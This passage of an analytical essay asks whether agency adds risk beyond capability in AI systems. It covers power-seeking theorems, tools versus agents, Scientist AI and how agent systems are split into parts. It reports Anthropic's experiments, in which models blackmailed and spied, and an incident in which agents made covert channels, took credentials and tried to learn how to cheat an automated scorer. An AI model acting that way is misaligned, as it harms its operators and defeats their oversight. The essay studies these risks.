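Participants were therefore responding to a real difference in who had chosen the method. But when Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, participants consistently rated the human as more of a cause than the AI, even when the two made the same decision or performed the same action. Adding the developer to the story lowered the user's rating but not the AI's. When the story divided the AI into a language model and an agentic component, participants saw the agentic component as more of a cause. Their judgements thus depended on what each party did, what kind of thing it was and who else was in the story. Because the stories were fictional and the participants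 spoke English, the results can't show how people elsewhere, or a court, would judge, but they fit the claim that people ascribe agency according to social expectations as well as facts about the system.

Ascription matters a good deal for liability. It is less useful for predicting behaviour, because a system that copies its files to an outside server does so whether or not anyone regards it as an agent. But it can still affect how dangerous the system is, because people who see a program as a competent colleague may give it passwords and stop checking its work. Misunderstanding can also make people more cautious. Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which some people hesitated to give an AI agent instructions because they didn't know how far it would go.

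### What a regulator or evaluator needs

Work on AI agents can begin without a definition. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) documents the agentic systems available at the end of 2024 and explicitly declines to define "AI agent". It uses Chan and colleagues' four characteristics as a guide, and excludes language models without a surrounding system and anything not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o. It also allows for a few important systems that don't strictly fit. Of the 67 systems listed, only 13 had a public safety policy and only 6 had any published external safety evaluation. A slightly different boundary would have changed the list, but probably not the finding that few systems had either.

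A law needs more precision than a survey because people can lose money or go to prison over it. Two inspectors examining the same system should be able to reach the same verdict before any harm occurs, and the company should be able to work out in advance whether the law applies. A phrase such as "significantly more agentic than ChatGPT-4o" meets none of these requirements, and it would become harder to apply as people stopped using that product. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that rules need gradations, because a single standard will be either too strict for a program that follows a fixed procedure or too lax for one that acts independently.

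A single scale is unlikely to work for everything. Wilson and colleagues object that a single scale of autonomy levels hides differences between settings, since a robot may need no help on a tidy factory floor but a lot in a crowded street. They cite the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has said measures of autonomy must cover many dimensions and serve many audiences. *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a 2026 review of 21 academic works, likewise lists attributes, not all of which appear in every work.

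A regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by leaving the word "agent" out of the operative part of a rule. The rule might require a person to review the activity of any system that can both make payments and run for more than 24 hours without approval. Inspectors can check both conditions from the system's permissions and logs, without averaging anything. The regulator also doesn't need to decide whether agency is a natural kind, as long as the rule doesn't rely on systems with these two features having others.

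The choice of boundary needs more care. If the rule applied to models, a company could argue that its model cannot make payments, because the scaffold makes them. If it applied to single programs, the company could split the work between two programs that take turns running for 23 hours. The rule should therefore cover everything that works together on a task, including successive runs that share a record. Lawyers would find loopholes in that wording too, but that is an ordinary drafting problem.

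Frame-dependence is harder for an evaluator to handle. A laboratory may not know which tools, memory and permissions customers will later add to its model, and it cannot calculate what the model will do with them. It can test several likely combinations, report exactly what each one contained, and limit its claims to those combinations. It should also repeat the tests after a major change to the scaffold, even if the weights are the same.

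For a regulator, the most serious obstacle is that agency has several parts and nobody knows how much each contributes to harm. The parts in this section's accounts were chosen by comparing earlier definitions or by arguing about concepts, not by testing which scores predict accidents or misconduct. A regulator can define a limit on how long a system runs unsupervised, or on how much it can spend, clearly enough, but has little evidence about which limit would prevent more harm.

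## Whether agency adds danger at a given level of capability

With so little evidence about which parts of agency lead to harm, the case that agency adds any danger of its own rests mainly on an argument:

1. A system that plans towards outcomes has a reason to seek whatever helps with most goals, such as money, access and continued operation.
2. It also adapts when people try to stop it.
3. An equally capable system that is not an agent does neither.
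4. Agency therefore adds a risk of its own, on top of the risk that comes with capability.

The conclusion follows only if "agent" has the same meaning throughout the argument. A short forum post, *Philosophy*, complains that pitches for AI safety often switch between two meanings. In the thin sense, an agent has some model of the world and makes and carries out plans. In the richer sense, it can act on many kinds of things, including other agents, and adjusts its actions as events unfold. A warehouse robot that plans a route around the shelves is an agent in the thin sense, but nobody expects it to seek money or outwit its owner. The premises are plausible only for agents in something closer to the richer sense, so the conclusion applies to fewer systems than it seems to.

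### What instrumental convergence establishes

The premise about money and access relies on instrumental convergence. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known statement of that idea, some things would help with a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that these things would be useful from the claim that agents will pursue them. He adds a third, much stronger claim, which the argument for an AI catastrophe needs: that agents will pursue such things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

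Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An AI agent with several goals might pass up an advantage for the same reason. To predict what it will do, we need to know how much it values the things it would have to give up to gain the advantage.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to derive a prediction mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their model contains a limited number of states, each of which gives the agent a reward. The agent cares less about later rewards, by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Its power in state $s$ is:

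$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R$ is the total reward the best possible behaviour would earn from $s$ onwards, and $R(s)$ is the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer affect. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

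For example, an agent might choose between switching itself off, a state it can never leave, and entering a room with three states, where it can move freely among them. If each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the power of being off is 0.5, the average of one such number. In the room, the agent can go to the best of the three states and stay there, so its power is 0.75, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

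The theorems rest on counting the ways rewards can be rearranged among states, so they don't depend on that assumption about rewards. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Switching off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues concluded that optimal agents would generally avoid being shut down. They also conjectured that agents that give enough weight to future rewards would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

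Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is different from seeking to disempower people. "Power" in the theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and an agent that wants to save whales would seek it too. He also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

Another objection imagines a region called Dreamland, which an agent can enter but never leave, and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If we add nine Dreamland states to the example, the best of the thirteen states is in Dreamland in 69% of the possible orders, in the room in 23%, and off in 8%. If we can predict behaviour by counting orders, developers can make most agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would notice that the nine states are nearly the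 same and value them alike, we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states, and the argument about shutdown loses its support.

Thorstad's last objection is that harm can be unlikely even if most rearrangements of an agent's values would lead to it. A man who helps an old lady across the road could also have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Most ways of shuffling the values he places on these four outcomes would make him a criminal, but that doesn't mean he only narrowly avoided becoming one, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Training does not assign an AI system's goals at random either.

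These are good objections to using the theorems as a forecast. They are weaker against the claim that agency adds some risk, which requires only that agents sometimes cause harm by seeking an advantage that a non-agent would not pursue. For example, an AI agent that steals a password to finish a report increases expected harm, even though it comes nowhere near disempowering humanity.

Thorstad is also too quick to infer what language models will do from what they understand. He accepts that systems will be misaligned to some degree, but points out that a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would do no great damage. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else that it would accept disempowerment to get it. He doubts that modern systems will be that misaligned, because they understand morality and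 instructions well. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

He also discusses a simple game-playing agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests it was supposed to open. He argues that a model trained on a vast range of text is less likely to do this because it can explain why it would be a mistake. But the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes picked up useless keys. Picking up a key is trivial, but it shows that a system may have a habit even when it could explain why the habit is a mistake.

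Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a conclusion between those of Turner and Thorstad. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that the claim predicts much, because we often can't say which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. Suppose an AI agent must choose between a large budget and access to the email accounts of a thousand officials. The budget would be more useful for building a factory, and the accounts for changing a law. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, presumably because that much power would serve either goal. If he is right, agency may add little danger to weak systems but a great deal to very strong ones, and safety tests on today's systems could underestimate the danger.

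### Habits, improvised strategies and obstacles

When an AI system loses access to a file server in the middle of a task, it may draw on broad habits from training, such as trying again, waiting or asking the user. Or it may reason its way to a method that never appeared in its training. Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, and much of the worry that an agent will adapt is about where they fall.

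With enough testing, an operator can learn most of a system's habits and check that none of them defeats the off switch, but no one can list strategies the system has yet to invent. The more a system improvises, the less an operator should rely on a single safeguard or on tests that cover only familiar obstacles.

But inventing strategies is also a skill, so comparing a system that improvises with one that acts from habit may not hold capability fixed. The two systems should be equally good at getting around an obstacle when told to, and differ only in how often they do it unasked, as in the test with revoked permissions.

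A system near the habit end of the scale can still be dangerous. If training includes thousands of blocked tasks and rewards the system for finishing them anyway, it may learn so many workarounds that it seems to improvise until it meets a new kind of obstacle. Adaptation doesn't require planning. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without planning to, and a developer who repeatedly retrains a model on whatever got past a filter could produce a similar result by accident. The claim that non-agents never adapt to attempts to stop them is therefore too strong.

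Not every planner adapts to every obstacle. A chess engine finds inventive replies to its opponent's threats but does nothing to avoid being switched off. A planner adapts when it can represent the obstacle and getting past it would serve its goal. It can then find a way around within a single run, while evolution needs many generations, so the planner's operator has less time to notice.

### Danger from strong optimisation

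Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that the danger comes from how good a system's answers are, and that agents are only the means of doing damage. The essay imagines a very capable text predictor with no wants and no lasting memory, which can think for the equivalent of about ten seconds at a time. Its owner needs a lot of paperclips by tomorrow and asks for the best way to get them. The model recommends buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, it writes a short program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each one, and run all the code.

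The model outputs a program that tries many ideas at once because it has learned to give good answers, and such a program is one. It has no hidden goal of becoming an agent. The owner reads the program and decides not to run it.

Veedrac then considers what else might have happened. The program might have crashed or sent many unwanted orders. But one of the calls to the model might also have produced code to track the remaining time, because that helps with the task. Later calls might have added error handling and a shared record of results. The model would have been no more capable than when it recommended online shopping, but eventually a network of programs would have spread across the owner's computers, and its best-organised branch would have shut down the others.

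Veedrac thinks rules against agents do not solve this problem, because agents are among the most effective tools available and a system good at finding effective answers will keep arriving at them. If the owner forbids the model to call itself, it can suggest using another model. If the owner accepts only advice about a new paperclip factory, the best advice may involve self-replicating machines, which anyone with the right instructions could turn into a weapon. A dog, by contrast, has goals and acts on them, but it is not capable enough to threaten humanity.

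This account should be restricted to requests that leave many kinds of action open, such as a request for lots of paperclips or an instruction to grow a business as much as possible. Strong optimisation is dangerous in those cases. Measuring a plank to the nearest atom also takes extraordinary precision, but it produces only a number, and a perfect chess move is equally harmless.

In the story, no harm occurs as long as the owner doesn't run the program, and this is also the best reply to the story's argument. Veedrac accepts that "without the agent it is easier to abstain from optimizing the wrong things". Suppose, for illustration, that one answer in 1,000 contains a harmful plan, and that a person who reads the answers before acting on them catches 95% of those plans. Harm then follows from one answer in 20,000. A system that acts on its own answers without review causes harm once in 1,000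 answers, twenty times as often.

If the plans become so sophisticated that the reader catches only half of the harmful ones, acting without review just doubles the risk. It adds almost no risk if users already run whatever code they receive without looking. The relative danger from agency therefore depends on how well people check the output of non-agentic systems, and it may shrink as that output becomes harder to understand. This works against Tarsney's reason for expecting agency to matter more in stronger systems, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

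### When people supply the planning

In another account of how a system without agency could cause a catastrophe, humans do the planning. A state intelligence service might have a system extraordinarily good at breaking into networks and influencing people, but which never sets its own goals. The service's officers want power over a rival country. They draw up a plan, divide it into steps the system can carry out, decide when to act, and hide the operation from anyone who might stop it. Instrumental convergence applies to the officers too, since power is useful for most human goals.

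Stuxnet, a computer program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a limited precedent for dangerous software without agency in any rich sense. The attack depended on years of human planning and intelligence work. A more general AI system could help people carry out harmful plans in many fields at once, and copying it would cost almost nothing. This danger might also arrive before danger from independent AI agents, because many people already have such plans.

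One might object that the officers and the system together form an agent, so the catastrophe still requires agency. Defenders of the account answer that it matters where the planning happens, because laws and access controls constrain people in ways they don't constrain a machine's goals. The officers also have to communicate with the system and with one another, which leaves traces, and each officer can direct only a limited number of copies at once.

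This answers the objection well, but it also supports the view that agency in the machine adds danger. If an officer can supervise ten copies, an organization with 100 officers can run only 1,000. Copies that plan for themselves aren't limited by the number of officers, and they leave fewer messages for investigators to find. They could do more than supervised copies with the same technical skill, and would be harder to catch.

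In symbols, let $H$ be serious harm, $C$ a given level of capability and $A$ the system's being an agent. Both rival accounts give good reasons to accept the first of these statements, but the argument for agency as a source of risk needs only the second:

$$P(H\mid C,\text{not }A)>0$$

$$P(H\mid C,A)>P(H\mid C,\text{not }A)$$

A catastrophe may not require an agent, but an agent may still make one more likely, just as smoking makes lung cancer much more likely even though people who have never smoked also get it. The argument's third premise is therefore false if it means that a non-agent is safe. But the argument still works if the premise is only that, at equal capability, a non-agent is less likely than an agent to seek influence or get around safeguards unless someone directs it to.

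Even the weaker version may not apply to every kind of harm. A tool without goals of its own has no reason to refuse an order, while an agent that cares about human welfare might refuse to help the officers attack a hospital. If refusing counts as exercising agency, then more agency could reduce the risk from malicious users while increasing the risk that a system acts against everyone's wishes. A developer who expects most harm to come from malicious users might reasonably want a system with somewhat more agency.

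### Anthropic's experiments

In 2025, Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment, in which a model independently and intentionally chooses a harmful action. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces part of the company's account. Anthropic compared the danger to an insider threat, in which a trusted employee begins to work against their employer. The harmful behaviour appeared when models had enough autonomy and faced obstacles to their goals. In one scenario, for example, a model could use blackmail to try to prevent an imminent event.

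In Anthropic's experiments, models from every major provider tested at least sometimes took harmful actions, including blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could have led to someone's death. Anthropic attributed this behavior to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion or error. If that interpretation is right, the experiments support the premise that agents adapt to people who get in their way.

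"At least some willingness" could mean anything from rare to regular misbehavior. Anthropic designed the scenarios, so the results show what models may do under a particular kind of pressure, but not how often they will face it at work. At the time, the company knew of no such case in real use. The blackmail scenario involved an imminent event, and Anthropic noted that a model might also act over a longer period against a person who was not yet a threat.

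The reported behaviour came from models that could act with some autonomy. If someone had described the same situation to the same models in a chat and asked for advice, they might have recommended blackmail just as often. In that case, the experiments would have revealed a flaw in the models' judgement that exists with or without agency, and autonomy would only have let the models act on it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

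AI agents did real-world harm in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards off. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, intending them to work separately and without internet access. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined the records on OpenAI's premises.

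*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim was to find out how the automated scorer for their tasks worked, so that they could make cheating look like a real solution.

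Some of this behaviour is what we would expect from instrumental convergence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that stopped considering what would help their own task and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. When one approach failed, the agents tried others, and some coordinated the work of hundreds of other agents. No person had told them to do any of this.

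Obstacles seem to have mattered here too. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their shared channel. Agents that couldn't solve their tasks may have looked for other ways to succeed. But agents with easier tasks may also have finished before they could discover the channel, so the figures don't prove that obstacles made agents more willing to break rules.

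The incident also weakens Thorstad's argument from moral understanding. Many agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. One hesitated over causing unauthorised harm, then went ahead when another agent told it to. GPT-4o's sensible answer about cancer research shows that a model can identify a wrong, but not that it will refrain from one in the middle of a long task while hundreds of other agents urge it on. Other agents refused. Some left as soon as they saw what was happening, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

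Other details don't fit well with the simple picture of a planner that protects itself. Some agents risked their own chance of success, or ended their runs early, to get information for the other agents. A few had decided that their own attempts were already worthless, so they had little to lose. This behavior is consistent with instrumental convergence if the agents' goal had become the success of the group, but nobody could have predicted it without knowing that goal.

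The effort was also unnecessary. The agents believed the scorer would check how they got their answers, but it did not, so many of them could have passed by submitting an answer they got by cheating. In this case, a planner with a more accurate understanding of its situation would have done less damage.

It is also unclear how much of the behaviour was improvised. OpenAI found that similar conduct, such as searching for hidden files and testing the limits of the tools provided, became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and training had reinforced it. Unauthorised communication also rose during training. In early July, OpenAI had rebuilt the system that contained an earlier shared channel, erasing the old messages, but agents in new runs created another channel within days. Because the messages were gone, the new channel looks more like a result of the same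 tendencies than a plan that survived an attempt to stop it.

These accounts have limits. OpenAI was reporting on its own failure. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from the company, but it could remove non-public information from their text. They say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

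### What a non-agentic comparison would add

Neither Anthropic's experiments nor the Hugging Face attack shows how much of the harm was due to agency, because neither included an equally capable system that was not an agent. Two findings from the attack come closest to such a comparison.

About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that Wijk and colleagues describe as highly persistent, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the two models are comparable in scale. These percentages don't establish that persistence made the difference, because they also depend on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. Models of similar scale can also differ in skill.

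After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during these tasks. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's scaffold and standing instructions, which suggests that a developer can greatly change a system's tendencies without retraining it. However, the instructions may only have made the rules clearer, and a system that follows rules is not necessarily less of an agent. To attribute the fall to reduced agency, OpenAI would also need to show that the model remained about as good at its assigned work.

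A more direct experiment would use one model in two roles, agent and adviser. The agent would run in a loop and carry out its own decisions. The adviser would have the same information and time to think, but could only recommend the next step to a person. Researchers would give both versions tasks with obstacles and count how often each took or recommended a harmful step.

If the agent chose a harmful step in 12 of 100 runs and the adviser recommended one in 11 of 100, most of the danger would come from the model's answers, as Veedrac's account predicts, and the loop would add little beyond carrying them out. If the adviser recommended one in only 1 of 100, something about acting in a loop would produce most of the tendency. The investigators should also record how often people followed the harmful advice, since that determines how much safer an adviser is in practice.

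The hard part is deciding what the adviser sees. At each step of a loop, a model only receives a record and produces more text. If investigators gave the adviser the agent's own record and instructions, it would tend to produce the same output, and they would learn nothing from the comparison. The adviser's record has to come from people who carried out its earlier recommendations, except those they thought were wrong. For a task that takes agents several days, this would require many hours of work from people good enough at the task not to hold the adviser back.

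## Whether agency can be limited separately from capability

If an AI adviser that only recommends steps can do nearly everything that an agent can, developers can limit agency and keep most of the benefits of a capable system. But if useful advisers always turn into agents, or lose their customers to agents, limiting agency amounts to limiting capability. People began arguing about this well before anyone could build an adviser or an agent capable enough to worry them.

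### Tools that show their plans

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied how to make advanced AI safe, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument. His main example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings.

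On Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely effects and other high-scoring options. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can make a system explain actions instead of carrying them out, without changing its intelligence. Karnofsky thought this separation was possible for practically all existing software and expected, though not with great confidence, that it would be possible for much more general systems.

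*Tools versus agents* illustrates the idea with a request to prevent human suffering. The system finds two plans. One is to kill everyone, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A tool shows both plans to the user, who can reject the first because it is obviously bad.

Karnofsky also answered the objection that a tool may need more data to score its options, and that collecting data is itself a kind of action. He replied that the tool can recommend collecting the data and explain why, and that people can stop reviewing particular kinds of request once experience shows they are safe. Another objection was that somebody will build agents anyway to get ahead of rivals. He thought the remedy was security against reckless people, who would be unlikely to slow down to use a theory of safe agents even if one existed.

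Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that much of the difficulty lies in getting the tool to explain its recommendations. The full explanation for a chess computer's recommended pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, no human can check that the protein will fold as predicted. The tool therefore has to choose what to tell the user, and its programmers have to decide what counts as a good choice. If they score it on how happy the user ends up, it may score well by persuading the user to take drugs.

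*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) offers a partial answer. Programmers can score advice by how well things would go if the client followed it, regardless of whether the client does. Suppose treatment A works for 80% of the patients who take it but only 10% will agree to take it, while treatment B works for 50% and 90% will agree. If the score assumes that patients follow the advice, A gets 0.8 and B gets 0.5. If the score is based on actual results, A gets only 0.08 and B gets 0.45, but frightening patients until 90% accept A would raise A's score to 0.72. Scoring actual results therefore rewards the system for frightening patients, while scoring advice as if it were followed does not, because A's score stays at 0.8 however many patients agree.

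This removes one incentive to manipulate people, but it doesn't help a client who can't judge the advice. Drexler also recognises that competition may favour systems whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons. Tools are safer than agents mainly where people can understand a plan well enough to reject it.

### Whether agents outcompete tools

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, argues that tools will lose to agents even if the tools are safe, partly because human review slows them down. If a person's review takes a share $h$ of the time needed for each decision, improving the AI can never make the whole process more than $1/h$ times as fast, a limit that doesn't apply to a competitor that skips the review. This is a case of Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process gains from speeding up one part of it. If the AI takes ten minutes to write a plan and a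 person takes ten minutes to check it, $h$ is 0.5, and even an instant AI would only double the speed.

Reviewers can also become a source of mistakes. In advanced chess, where people and programs play as teams, the people at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Branwen writes that by around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

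Branwen's second argument is that choosing actions makes a system more intelligent. A network can choose which parts of an image to concentrate on and how long to work on a hard case. It can also choose what to learn from. For example, a classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat can select more cat images to train on. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, and became superhuman after playing against itself, which took it into positions missing from the human games. A robot arm that only studied random movements would learn little about gripping, because few of those movements would end in a grip. It needs to try its best guess, see what happens and try again.

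The essay also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always limit itself to answering questions. Branwen notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof doesn't show how much better the agent would be, and a small advantage might not justify the added risk.

Most of these examples concern choices that stay inside a calculation. A network can decide which part of an image to examine without access to a bank account, and AlphaGo's practice games changed nothing outside its computers. These examples show that banning all choices would hurt performance, but developers can allow such choices and still withhold the power to send emails or spend money. The robot arm is better evidence for Branwen's view, since a system that needs to learn about the world may have to act in it. Even then,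 developers can often confine the practice to a laboratory or a simulation.

An undated forum comment, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, says both sides were "fairly wrong". AI systems had become more general than supporters of tool AI expected, but they were also "extremely non-agentic", which surprised the commenter. Language models showed that a system can have a great deal of general ability without much tendency to act. Companies have since put those models to work for days at a time, as Branwen's argument about economic pressure would predict. Branwen was also struck by how well GPT-3, an early large language model, imitated agents after learning only to predict text. Training a system without rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that it will behave like a tool.

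### Services instead of a general agent

Drexler doubts that general agents will have such a large advantage. His alternative, comprehensive AI services, is a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded task. Some of these systems develop new services. Together they could do anything a general agent could, but none would need lasting goals about the world.

Translation is his clearest example. A translation system turns one text into another and then stops. Knowing a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry might improve its translations, but would not give it a reason to make plans for next year. Optimising it for both quality and cost would concentrate its computing on translation, because any other computing would be wasted. Strong optimisation narrows what this system does because its task has a clear end, whereas in Veedrac's paperclip story it produced ever broader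 plans.

Drexler also separates learning from acting. He describes self-driving cars that send their experience to a central developer, which trains a new version and tests it before release, so the cars improve without any car rewriting itself. AI research could speed up in the same way, with many specialised systems helping to build better ones while people decide which products to release.

On competition, he distinguishes tactical decisions from strategic ones. A trading firm or an army may have to let a machine react within milliseconds. Decisions about which market to enter or whether to go to war have higher stakes, but they are slow enough for people to evaluate advice, so companies have little reason to hand them over. This is a good reply to Branwen's argument about speed, but it assumes that people want to keep strategic decisions. When GPT-5.6 Sol was told to grow an app business,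 it was given the strategic decisions as well as the work, though only as an experiment.

Drexler expected broad abilities to come mostly from combining components trained for narrower tasks. Large language models fit this poorly, since the same weights can translate, write code and plan. His proposal still works as advice about how to use them, because a company can give a general model one bounded task and end the run when the task is done. But he also warns that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents", and that services working together could develop unintended agent-like behaviour. Limits on each service would not prevent this, or stop people from using the services to build an agent that tries to make as much money as possible.

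### Scientist AI

Karnofsky's and Drexler's proposals mostly limit what a system does with its abilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a different kind of system, called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without preferring any particular outcome.

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to affect the world) and goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but one trained to give double weight to a particular answer does. They argue that losing control of an AI system requires all three properties, so removing any one of them should prevent most such disasters.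 As a precaution, they try to eliminate goal-directedness and also greatly reduce affordances.

Scientist AI would have two parts. The world model proposes theories about what caused the data. The inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues describe the calculations in words, which correspond to these formulas:

$$P(T\mid D)\propto P(D\mid T)\,2^{-\ell(T)},\qquad P(Y\mid X,D)=\sum_T P(Y\mid X,T)\,P(T\mid D)$$

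$T$ is a theory, $D$ is the data, and $\ell(T)$ is the number of bits needed to write the theory down. The first formula gives more weight to theories that fit the data and are short. In the second, $X$ is a question with its context and $Y$ is a possible answer. The probability of the answer is an average over all theories, weighted by how credible each one is.

For example, suppose an AI agent asks to delete some files, and two theories fit the evidence equally well. One takes 10 bits to state and implies that the files are spare copies, so deleting them has a 1% chance of causing harm. The other takes 12 bits and implies that they are the only backup, with a 60% chance of harm. The shorter theory is $2^2=4$ times as credible, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The probability of harm is then 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 12.8%. If the operator blocks anything above 5%, the agent can't delete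 the files. A system that used only the more credible theory would have estimated 1% and allowed the deletion. But in 100 cases like this one, the 5% limit would also block about 87 harmless deletions, making the agent less useful.

Averaging over every possible theory would take far too long, so a neural network has to approximate the result. One method uses generative flow networks, which learn to produce each explanation with a probability proportional to its credibility. Ordinary reward-based training can instead converge on a single good explanation.

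Scientist AI would also separate what is true from what people say. A model that imitates text learns from the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" that people write such things. Scientist AI would treat the sentence as evidence that someone wrote it, and estimate separately whether it is true. This separation is meant to keep it from adopting the motives of people who lie or exaggerate.

The main safeguard against hidden goals is that each question has one correct probability, given the world model. A system that reports this probability cannot choose a different answer to influence the reader. It also keeps no memory between questions that could sustain a plan. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the answers closer to the correct probabilities, making the system safer.

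They also consider how agency could return:

- A user could ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The user and the software would then form an agent, whatever the model was trained to do.
- The network will only approximate the correct probabilities. Its errors leave room for answers other than the correct one, and those errors might follow a harmful pattern.
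- A prediction can change what it predicts. A forecast that a candidate will win may bring that candidate votes. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence.

The imagined world is a way to remove the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts, but people in the real world will still read the forecast and react to it. As a further precaution, a second copy of Scientist AI could estimate the danger of releasing each answer and block risky ones. A similar copy could check the actions of ordinary AI agents. Bengio and colleagues require any such guard to be at least as capable as the system it guards, so that the system can't easily get around it.

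Much of this remains a plan. When Bengio and colleagues published it, researchers had used these methods to produce theories in particular fields that were short enough for a network much smaller than those in leading AI systems. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had shown the methods would work at a larger scale. In the short term, they propose adapting an existing leading model as a guard, which would provide weaker assurances because that model has already learned to imitate people. The guarantee of correct answers applies in the limit of unlimited computing power, and gives little indication of how wrong a real system might be on an unfamiliar question. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to pursue the work.

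### Dividing an agent into parts

If a user can turn Scientist AI into an agent by adding a goal and a loop, it helps to know what each part contributes. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas divide agency into four parts: goals, implementation capacity (the ability to act), situational awareness and planning capacity. By situational awareness they mean understanding whatever in the world is relevant to the goal, which is broader than a system's knowledge of itself. For example, someone who wants tea has a goal, hands to make it with, knowledge of where the kettle is, and the ability to work out that they should go downstairs and switch it on.

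One person usually has the goal, knows the situation, makes the plan and acts on it, but people often divide these roles. A coach makes the plan for a client, who describes the situation and acts. A doctor who diagnoses a patient and prescribes treatment to follow at home supplies both the plan and the knowledge of the situation. An employee who builds a website to a brief does the work and some of the planning, while the employer supplies the goal.

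A hospital could divide an AI system in a similar way to buy its medicines:

1. A manager writes the goal, which is to spend less without running out of anything.
2. A monitoring program reports stock levels and prices.
3. A language model with no memory between calls receives the goal and the report, and returns a list of orders.
4. An ordering program places any order under £500 and rejects the rest.

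None of these programs is much of an agent alone. The language model has no record of whether anyone followed yesterday's list, and the ordering program would buy anything cheap enough. But if the hospital runs the steps every hour, the whole system keeps adjusting its orders to reach the manager's goal. When a supplier runs out, the next report shows the shortage and the next list names another supplier. By the tests that Flint and Kenton et al. propose, the assembled system is an agent, or close to one.

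Dividing the system still has advantages. The goal is written as a sentence that the manager can read and change. An auditor can inspect every message between the parts, and the hospital can stop all purchases by switching off one program. If a pharmacist has to approve each list, the system as a whole still pursues the goal, but only as fast as the pharmacist can approve the lists.

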